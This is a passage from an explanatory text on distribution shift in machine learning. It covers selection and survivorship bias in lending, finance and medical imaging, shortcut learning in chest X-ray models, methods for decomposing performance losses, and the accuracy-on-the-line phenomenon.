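One approach is to detect the current regime and adjust to it. The three-regime detector in Lee's study took 6.6 days on average to recognize a switch and identified the regime correctly only 47.6% of the time. The most common regime covered 53.6% of days between 1990 and 2024, so always guessing that one would probably have been at least as accurate. A faster version took 0.2 days and was right 50.5% of the time. The regimes that best fit the data also may not be the ones that matter to a trader. In Lee's best-fitting model, the regime labeled "crisis" included none of the days of the 2008 financial crisis. In August 2007, the worst losses came within four days, so a detector that took a week to recognize the change would have reacted after they were over.

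Slower changes leave more time to react. Daniel and Moskowitz built a momentum strategy that shrinks or reverses its positions when a recent market decline and high volatility make a crash more likely. It roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio of ordinary momentum. They found similar results in other countries and types of asset, which makes coincidence less likely. However, they designed the strategy after the crash of 2009, and its advantage depends heavily on a few episodes.

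Another approach is to choose a model that does reasonably well in every known regime, so that nobody has to detect the current one. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (Le Grice, 2026) tuned five types of model on about 300 large US companies to find settings that worked in three market regimes. A combination of two of the models then earned 51% in 2025, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.44 and almost no dependence on the overall market.

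This is better than luck would usually produce, since the best of five strategies with no skill would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 over one year. But the standard error is about 1, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.4. Le Grice reports that the signals stayed better than chance in all four quarters of 2025, but one year of data is little evidence of how a method copes with changing regimes, such as a crash like those of 2008 or 2009. The study also dropped companies with missing prices, which may have introduced survivorship bias by removing some of those that failed.

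## Selection bias and survivorship bias

Le Grice dropped companies with missing prices, and some of those companies had probably failed. This kind of distortion is called selection bias, and it occurs when a case's properties affect whether it enters the data. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, and a hospital takes X-rays mainly of people who feel ill. A model trained on such data can do badly even if nothing in the world changes, because it is also used on the kinds of cases the data left out.

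### What selection does to the learned relationship

Bayes' rule relates the pattern in the selected cases to the pattern in the whole population:

P(y|x, selected) = P(y|x) · P(selected|x,y) / P(selected|x)

A model trained on the selected cases learns the left-hand side, while its user usually wants P(y|x). The fraction measures the distortion.

If selection depends on x alone, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the result is covariate shift. Suppose a lender approves every applicant who earns more than €2,000 a month and rejects everyone else. High earners are more common in its loan records than among its applicants, but the default rate at each income above €2,000 is correct. The lender has no repayment data below €2,000, so a model has to extrapolate there.

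If selection depends on y even among cases with the same x, the relationship itself changes. Take applicants with the same income, 30% of whom would default. A loan officer interviews them and notices things that the database doesn't record. The officer approves 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would default, or 68% overall. Among approved applicants,

P(default | income, approved) = 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.68 ≈ 18%

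A model trained on the approved loans learns this 18% default rate, which is correct as long as the officer keeps screening applicants. If the bank replaces the officer with the model, the default rate rises to 30%.

Selection multiplies the odds of default by the ratio of the two approval rates, here 0.4/0.8, or one half. Anyone who knew that ratio could double the model's odds and recover the 30%. But the loan records don't contain the ratio, because nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted.

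Selection can also depend on y alone, as when researchers collect equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. The result is label shift.

### Berkson's paradox

Selection can create a correlation between two things that are unrelated in the population. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described this effect in hospital patients in 1946. In a made-up example, 10% of people have diabetes, 10% have gallbladder disease, and neither disease makes the other more likely.

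| Group | People | Chance of admission | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

In the population, 10% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 75 of the 525 patients with diabetes have gallbladder disease (14%), compared with 450 of the 531 patients without diabetes (85%). Patients without diabetes had to be there for some other reason, usually gallbladder disease.

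A model trained on the hospital's records would therefore treat diabetes as strong evidence against gallbladder disease. That rule works well on other inpatients but fails on the general public. More records from the same hospital would seem to confirm the rule.

Selection bias can also occur in lending. If a loan officer approves people with low incomes only when they make an unusually good impression, approved applicants with low incomes will tend to have made better impressions than other approved applicants. The impression isn't in the database, so a model trained on the loans will underestimate the risk of a low income.

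### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman proposed a remedy in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). It uses one equation for the outcome and another for selection:

y = βx + ε

selected if γz + u > 0

Here z stands for the recorded variables that affect selection, while ε and u stand for everything unrecorded that affects the outcome and selection, respectively. If the officer's impression predicts repayment, ε and u are correlated. Let ρ be their correlation and σ the standard deviation of ε, and let u have a standard deviation of 1. The average outcome among selected cases is then

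E[y | x, z, selected] = βx + ρσ · φ(γz)/Φ(γz)

where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The ratio φ/Φ is 0.80 for an applicant who had a 50% chance of approval and 0.11 for one who had a 95% chance. The adjustment is larger for the first applicant because someone approved against the odds probably had more unrecorded points in their favor.

Heckman's method first fits the selection equation to all cases, including the rejected ones, and computes the ratio for each selected case. It then regresses the outcome on x and this ratio, so that β no longer absorbs the effect of selection.

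The formula assumes that ε and u follow a joint normal distribution. In practice, the method also needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, such as how busy the loan office was on the day of the application. Without one, the ratio depends only on the inputs already in the regression and is often close to a linear function of them. The regression can then separate the effect of selection from βx only through the ratio's slight curvature, which comes from the normality assumption. The selected data can't show whether that assumption is right, because the outcomes needed to test it are missing.

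### Loans to randomly chosen applicants

Hand's loan data, described in the first section, cover only people the bank had lent to. Most lending studies have the same limitation, and they also test their corrections for it on approved loans. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) had a better test, because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 applicants for small loans in Spain at random, including people it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% for the 39,579 applicants Monedo had approved in the usual way.

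Selection may not explain the whole difference. The data also include 18,047 rejected applications, which would mean that Monedo approved 69% of applicants. At that approval rate, the overall default rate would have been only 58% even if every rejected applicant had defaulted. Elsewhere the paper gives a past approval rate of 20–40%, which is easier to reconcile with the 66%. If Monedo had approved 30%, about 78% of rejected applicants would have had to default to produce a 66% default rate. Either many rejected applications are missing from the data, or the random loans date from a riskier period.

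Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on the ordinary loans, with various corrections, and tested them on the random ones.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC on random loans |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 |
| Assume that all would default | 0.668 |
| Heckman-type model for yes-or-no outcomes | 0.744 |
| Heckman's two steps with decision trees | 0.803 |
| Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the whole population | 0.804 |
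| Add selected rejected applicants with estimated outcomes | 0.817 |

Kozodoi and colleagues propose the most accurate method. It first discards the rejected applicants who are least like approved ones, since a model can predict little about them, and those who are most like approved ones, since they add little information. A simple model then predicts outcomes for the rest, and the method adds the applicants with the most confident predictions to the training data. Among the applicants that the final model ranked as safest, the share of bad loans fell from 23.9% to 22.1%. This gain is useful to a lender but small compared with the difference between 39% and 66%.

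The formula may explain why the corrections achieved so little. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so they depended mostly on recorded inputs, and selection on x leaves P(y|x) unchanged. Full automation also left Heckman's method without a variable that affected only approval. In simulations, the Heckman model did better than the proposed method only when more than 20% of the automatic decisions were overridden because of hidden information.

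Selection harmed the evaluation of the models far more than their training. When the researchers estimated a model's AUROC from approved loans, the estimate differed from the value on the random loans by about 0.12. They reduced this error to about 0.01 by giving each rejected applicant a random outcome, drawn using the default probability from an existing scoring model, and averaging the results over many draws. In one simulation, the estimate based on approved applicants was that 1.4% of a model's future loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. A lender that trusted such an estimate would approve too many people, even if its model were as good as the data allowed.

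### X-rays from different hospitals

The pneumonia network mentioned in the first section was trained on X-rays from hospitals with very different patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels were also more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia.

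A network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both sources combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. The combined score can exceed both because AUROC measures how often the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, and combining the sources adds pairs in which the two patients come from different places. In about 73% of all pairs, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, regardless of what the lungs look like, gets all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues found that this rule has an AUROC of 0.861.

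Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the pictures from each of the two. Technicians place a small metal token in the picture to mark left or right, and its style differs between hospitals, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify an NIH picture.

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. Much of the drop probably occurred because the shortcut had inflated the first score, not because learning it made the network worse on new X-rays. Networks trained on only one of the hospitals scored lower in Indiana, at 0.725 and 0.756. The Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these differences are uncertain, but they give no sign that combining the hospitals did harm.

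A controlled experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The small number of Indiana cases makes the size of that fall uncertain too, but the gain clearly didn't carry over to Indiana.

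Training on a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient from emergency department images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%).

### COVID-19 and later chest X-ray studies

Early networks for detecting COVID-19 learned from data in which an X-ray's source determined its label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated one such dataset, with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays of patients without the disease. A network trained on it did very well on held-out X-rays but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

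Published pictures may show more severe cases, which would make the Spanish ones harder to classify. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained. They also swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative picture. This divided the network's odds of COVID-19 by almost 300 for the positive picture and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The experiment covers only one pair of pictures, but it changes the suspected cause directly, so it is stronger evidence than the heatmaps that Clark and colleagues found unreliable.

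Networks trained on a second dataset also did much worse on outside data, even though its positive and negative images all came from one region of Spain. The two groups of images came from separate collections and different periods. DeGrave and colleagues add that testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that bases its predictions on a patient's sex will keep some of its accuracy without detecting the disease.

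How researchers assemble a dataset affects whether it contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks that respond only to a property such as sharpness or contrast could separate positive from negative images. They could in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This rules out the tested shortcuts in the three curated datasets, though others may remain.

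More recent studies find that the old public chest X-ray datasets are still easy to tell apart. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four such datasets an image came from. Its F1 score was 0.993, even though they had restricted the data to a single type of view. They also trained seven types of network to detect five findings, such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung, or their absence. One network trained on the NIH dataset had an AUROC of 0.921 on new images from that dataset, but scored only 0.723, 0.652 and 0.516 on the other three, the last barely better than guessing.

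These drops are far larger than those of the single-hospital networks in 2018, which lost between 0.03 and 0.09. The hospital shortcut can't be the direct cause, because each network was trained on only one dataset. Differences in labeling probably contributed, since two radiologists disagreed with many of the public labels in two of the datasets. The results are also erratic. Of the networks trained on one Boston hospital's pictures, one scored 0.860 on a Spanish dataset and a closely related network scored 0.485. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, so their individual figures are less reliable than the general finding that accuracy falls.

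Another shortcut comes from when doctors take the X-ray. Many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" were taken after doctors had inserted a chest drain to treat it. A network that has learned to look for the drain will miss patients who have not yet been treated, and they need the diagnosis most. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP. They cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. MedCLIP scored 0.840 and 0.812.

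The smaller gap is weak evidence of progress. Pedersen and colleagues kept MedCLIP's representation fixed and trained only linear classifiers on it, which left less opportunity for the drain to affect what the network learned. Software had also supplied the drain labels for pictures without a collapsed lung. When the researchers checked five of these pictures, they found drains in three that the software had labeled "no drain". Errors like these can hide a difference between the two groups.

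### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which the data include only cases that still exist when someone collects them. In the standard example, from the Second World War, analysts mapped the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat and recommended more armor where the holes were, according to *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (2020). The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the armor belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back.

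Investment funds that do badly tend to close, and many databases then drop them. Suppose the average fund returns 5% a year, but the fifth of funds that closed averaged −10%. The survivors' average s has to satisfy

0.8 · s + 0.2 · (−10%) = 5%

which gives s = 8.75%. The database overstates the return of a typical fund by 3.75 percentage points, although every figure in it is correct.

Survivorship bias usually grows with the length of the record. If 3% of funds close each year, a one-year record of surviving funds lacks 3% of the funds that existed at its start, but a 20-year record lacks 46%.

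Survivorship can also create a pattern that a model could learn. Suppose half of all funds return 5% every year, while the others return either 25% or −15%, with equal chances each year. Every fund's expected return is 5%, whatever it returned last year. But if every fund that has a −15% year closes, the only risky funds left after two years are those that earned 25% twice, so a high return in the first year appears to predict a high return in the second. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that survivorship can make fund performance look predictable when it isn't.

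Measured biases for US mutual funds are smaller than the bias in the first example. Ranse (2026), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, summarizes earlier estimates as 1–2% a year and attributes a figure of 1.4% to Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996). Ranse doesn't give the periods these numbers cover, so they are only a rough guide. Even 1% a year matters, since many funds charge about that much in fees.

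For individual stocks, the missing data are often the last return before a company leaves the exchange. In *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data* (1997), Tyler Shumway found that the main US database of share prices often lacked this return for companies removed for poor performance, and that the missing returns averaged about −30%. If 5% of the stocks in a portfolio disappear this way each year, leaving out their final losses overstates the portfolio's annual return by about 1.5 percentage points.

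Ranse measured a much larger bias for small Indian companies between 2016 and 2025. A portfolio of the 252 current members of the NIFTY Smallcap 250 index would have earned 26.17% a year, compared with 21.23% for a portfolio of all 1,437 stocks that had been in the index at some point. Over nine years, these returns would multiply an investment by about 8.1 and 5.7, respectively. The portfolio of current members also had a higher Sharpe ratio, at 1.16 against 1.06.

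Ranse's estimate is rough because the exchange doesn't publish past membership lists. Ranse reconstructed them by ranking stocks by daily trading value instead of market value, which determines membership. Trading value fluctuates a lot, so the reconstruction probably includes many stocks that were never in the index. Ranse reports that the method correctly identified all 252 current members, which is impossible because it selects only 250 stocks.

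Of the 1,437 stocks that left the index, about 16% disappeared from the exchange, 33% became too small for the index, and another 33% became too large. Ranse counts all three groups as sources of survivorship bias. But leaving out companies that outgrew the index should lower the survivors' average return, so this group probably offset part of the bias from the other two. A comparison that restored only the companies that disappeared or shrank might show a larger difference.

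### Falling stocks that always recover

A model trained on the past share prices of companies in today's index can wrongly learn to buy any share that has crashed. Suppose 100 companies in an index lost half their value ten years ago. Afterwards, 50 of them doubled in price and the other 50 went bankrupt. Someone who bought equal amounts of all 100 after the fall would have broken even. Of these 100, today's index contains only the 50 that recovered, so every 50% fall in the training data is followed by a 100% gain.

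In the selection formula, x is the past fall, y is the later return, and a company's chance of being in today's index depends heavily on y. A backtest on the same list of companies would confirm the rule, because the bankrupt companies are missing from the test data too. Unlike look-ahead bias in the inputs, this error remains even if the model sees only past prices on each trading day, because the choice of companies depends on information from the future.

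Historical membership lists solve this problem, but they can be hard to get. *A Multi-factor Adaptive Statistical Arbitrage Model* (2014) tested its strategy on the current members of the S&P 500 because past lists required a paid subscription. It acknowledges the survivorship bias but argues that the index changes too little from year to year to affect the general result. But if 4% of the members change each year, about a third have changed after ten years, and the companies that left did worse than average. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used 50 large S&P 500 companies chosen according to the index's membership at the time.

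### Test questions written in hindsight

Survivorship bias also affects tests of language models. Kong and colleagues found that only two of the 164 papers they reviewed on language models in finance (1.2%) discussed it. They point out that a benchmark is likely to favor survivors if its questions come from later news, as in the work of Dai and colleagues. The press writes more about active companies than about those that quietly left the market, so a program that picks topics by the amount of coverage rarely generates questions about failures.

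Suppose 5% of companies fail within a year, but only 1% of a benchmark's questions concern companies that failed. A model that always predicts survival is correct for 95% of all companies and scores 99% on the benchmark. A more useful model recognizes four fifths of the failures but wrongly predicts failure for 3% of the survivors. It is correct for about 96% of all companies and scores about 97% on the benchmark, so the benchmark wrongly ranks it below the first model.

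The training text may have the same slant, since people write more about large, long-lived companies. Kong and colleagues cite a finding that language models tend to favor large companies when the evidence conflicts. The finding fits their explanation, but large companies are less likely to fail, so some preference for them may be justified. To avoid survivorship bias in testing, they recommend including every company that existed on the date of the question, even if it later disappeared.

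## How large the losses are and what predicts them

A model may lose 20 points of accuracy because it is badly matched to its new conditions or because the new cases are hard for any model. Judging the loss therefore requires an estimate of the best achievable score on the new cases.

### Measuring a loss

Training a second model on plenty of data from the new conditions can help estimate how much of the loss comes from the mismatch with the training data. If the original model scores 90% on new examples from its training distribution and 70% under the new conditions, where the second model scores 75%, only 5 of the 20 points lost come from the mismatch.

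Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, instead divides the deployed model's loss by that of the best model for the new conditions. In the example, the error rates are 30% and 25%, so the deployed model makes 1.2 times as many errors as the best model.

The size of the loss also depends on the score used. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, includes a task of identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On cameras not used in training, a standard network's accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but its F1 score, averaged over species so that rare ones counted as much as common ones, fell from 47.0% to 31.0%.

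### Changed inputs and changed relationships

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a model's drop in performance into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. R_P(x) is the model's average loss on cases with input x when the labels follow the relation in P, and R_Q(x) is its average loss on those cases when the labels follow the relation in Q.

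The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both distributions. If the training data contain nobody over 25, they can't show how well the model would have predicted a 60-year-old's employment under the old relationship. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, with a density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both p and q are high. The total change in loss is the sum of three steps:

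- **From the training inputs to the shared ones:** E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- **From the old relationship to the new one:** E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
- **From the shared inputs to those in use:** E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

Suppose the training data are half young people and half middle-aged people, and the new data are half middle-aged and half old. On the training data, the model is wrong about 10% of the young and 20% of the middle-aged. On the new data, it is wrong about 26% of the middle-aged and 40% of the old, so its overall error rate rises from 15% to 33%. Only the middle-aged appear in both datasets, so S contains only them, and the three steps add 5 points (15% to 20%), 6 points (20% to 26%) and 7 points (26% to 33%).

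Real data have too many variables to sort into such groups. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to estimate the probability that a case came from the training data or the new data. With equal amounts of both, they weight each case by the estimated probability that it came from the other dataset, so cases typical of only one dataset get little weight. The method needs labels from the new conditions, but only enough to test a model, not to train one.

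To check the method, Cai and colleagues created shifts with known causes in US census data and trained models to predict employment. When the training data covered only people up to 25, the method assigned most of the loss to the third step, because the models had not seen older people in training. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, the method assigned a larger loss to the first step.

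In a third test, they trained a model on West Virginia data without education as an input and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method assigned much of the loss to the second step, the change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. The relationship had appeared to change only because the inputs lacked a variable that differed between the states.

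This division does not separate mismatch from difficulty. Suppose 90% of people with a certain profile have a job in the training data, but only 60% do in the new data. If a model predicts "employed" for all of them, its error rate rises from 10% to 40%, and the division attributes the whole increase to the second step. Yet "employed" is still the best prediction, so retraining would not help. If the share with a job had fallen to 10%, the model's error rate would have risen to 90%, and retraining would have brought it back to 10%.

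### What goes wrong in tables

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied real shifts in five tabular datasets, in which each case is a row of recorded facts such as age and occupation. It found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common type, although machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift. Namkoong, one of the researchers, reports that 169 pairs of training and target data showed a significant loss of accuracy, and that in 80% of them the loss came mainly from changes in P(y|x).

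Tables are probably more prone to this than photographs. A photograph of a cow usually contains everything needed to recognize the cow, while a row of census data leaves out much of what determines a person's income. In one of Namkoong's examples, a model that predicted income in California did worse in Puerto Rico, where the main language is different. The relationship between the inputs and income differed most for occupations that depend on language, and adding language to the inputs improved the predictions.

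The 80% counts only pairs with a significant loss, and many of the pairs are US states compared on the same few tasks, so it can't be taken as the share of all losses in practice that have this cause. The second step can also include label shift, which changes P(y|x) too.

Label shift, a change in how often each label occurs, seems to matter a lot in tabular data. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 binary classification tasks. Accuracy on the training distribution and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted distribution.

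Part of that link is arithmetic. If 80% of the correct answers under the training conditions are "yes", a model can score 80% by always answering "yes". Where only half of the correct answers are "yes", the same model scores 50%, a loss of 30 points, even though it never used the inputs. A model that does use the inputs can still get part of its accuracy under the training conditions from an uneven mix of labels.

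### Losses in different fields

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made the best-known measurement for images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The table lists this and other older benchmarks alongside more recent results, some of which earlier sections described.

| Data | What changed | Source | Loss |
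|---|---|---|---|
| Images | New pictures collected by the old procedure | Recht and colleagues, 2019 | 11 to 14 points of accuracy |
| Images | Yearbook portraits from later years | Holzinger and Colletti, 2026 | Accuracy from about 93% to 79% |
| Images | Street scenes at night instead of by day | Mahin and colleagues, 2026 | mAP50 from 0.68 to about 0.31 |
| Text | Toxic comments, worst demographic group instead of the average | Koh and colleagues, 2021 | Accuracy from 92.2% to 56.0% |
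| Tables | Students' answers at new schools | Gardner and colleagues, 2023 | 34.5 points of accuracy |
| Tables | Median of 15 tasks | Gardner and colleagues, 2023 | 5.1 points of accuracy |
| Medicine | Tissue samples from a new hospital | Koh and colleagues, 2021 | Accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3% |
| Medicine | Chest X-rays from three other datasets | Rafferty and Rajan, 2025 | AUROC from 0.921 to between 0.516 and 0.723 |

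The recent losses are no smaller than the old ones, but they come from fairly small networks trained for one task. The table also overrepresents large losses. For TableShift, Gardner and colleagues kept only datasets with a statistically significant loss, and researchers generally build benchmarks where they expect models to fail. Even so, 11 of the 15 TableShift losses are below 7 points. The largest was in predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and the smallest, 1.3 points, was in predicting income in a different region.

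Even a carefully measured loss can be hard to attribute, as the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shows. Recht and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the original pictures by checking how often people agreed with each label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that these agreement rates are noisy. New pictures that looked as clear as the originals had often received high agreement by chance, so the new set was harder than it seemed. After a correction for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

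### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals have used it, as Cai and colleagues note. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alarm threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

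Differences in the mix of patients and in how each side measured success may each explain part of the gap. In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The model then did about as well as chance. Orders for tests and antibiotics seem to have been among its best clues, much as chest drains were for networks that detect a collapsed lung. An evaluation that includes predictions made after those orders gives a higher score, even for the same patients.

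In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, which reflect what doctors already suspect. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, which addresses differences between hospitals.

### Easy questions for frontier models

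No one outside the companies that build the leading language models knows exactly what their training data contain, so outsiders can't say which questions resemble those data. They can instead vary a question slightly and see whether the model still answers correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, did this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

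In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the tests required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

This drop only partly reflects distribution shift. Repeating an identical question involves no shift, so a different answer reflects randomness in how the model generates text. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time, so requiring all four answers to be right would account for much of the drop even if the variants didn't reduce accuracy.

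Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. A model that answers the original correctly every time and a variant wrongly every time would be better evidence of a shift.

### Accuracy on the line

If a company has to choose among several models and has no data yet from the new conditions, it will probably choose the one with the best home score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this usually works. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy at home and away. On many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line once the researchers had converted the accuracies to a probit scale:

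Φ⁻¹(accuracy away) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where one point of accuracy is a larger relative change in errors or successes.

Suppose a = 1 and a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data and 70% on shifted data lies on the line. The equation then gives b ≈ −0.76. Models with 80%, 95% and 99% accuracy on familiar data would score 53%, 81% and 94% on shifted data. The gap falls from 27 points to 5 even though all these models lie on the same line, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that a model handles the shift unusually well.

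The fit was very close for ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996 across 219 models) and for satellite images from later years (0.984). Changing a model's size, training it longer or giving it more data from the same source only moved it along the line. The fit was looser for the wildlife photographs, and networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others.

The line also allows a fairer measure of how well a model handles a shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on the original test data. In the example, a model that scores 90% on the original data and 78% on the shifted data, where the line predicts 70%, has an effective robustness of 8 points. *Data Determines Distributional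 Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP has high effective robustness on several shifted versions of ImageNet.

A model with high effective robustness isn't always the better choice. Suppose a new training method lowers a model's home score from 90% to 80% and its away score from 70% to 65%. The line predicts 53% away for a model that scores 80% at home, so effective robustness is 12 points, even though the model has become less accurate in both places. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in away accuracy from before the intervention to after it, which here is −5 points.

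### Where the line breaks

An upward line is surprising given the spurious features described earlier. On Colored MNIST, the network that used color was more accurate in training than the one given only gray digits, but far less accurate on the test set. If such features were common, models that are more accurate on data like their training data should often be less accurate when conditions differ. Many researchers took the upward lines as evidence that such features are rare.

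But accuracy under training conditions does not always predict accuracy under new ones. In the tissue samples from WILDS, networks with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Namkoong reports that the correlation holds in tabular data only when changes in the inputs dominate. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 in tabular data, but that figure pools 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others under both training and new conditions, which produces a correlation even if accuracy under training conditions is useless for choosing between models on any one task.

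The line can also slope downward, so that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data have lower accuracy when conditions change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mislabeled examples combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. A model can use irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which makes it sensitive to changes in those features.

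Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that an upward line for a whole dataset can hide a downward line for a large part of it. Their method, OODSelect, looks for that part in three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the home data, and record which of the away examples each one classifies correctly.
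2. Give every away example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between home accuracy and weighted away accuracy as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight near a chosen number of examples.
3. Select the examples accordingly, then measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

Salaudeen and colleagues studied models that had learned from four datasets to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and tested them on a fifth dataset. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original datasets and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of these images (77%), it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the original datasets tended to be less accurate on this subset.

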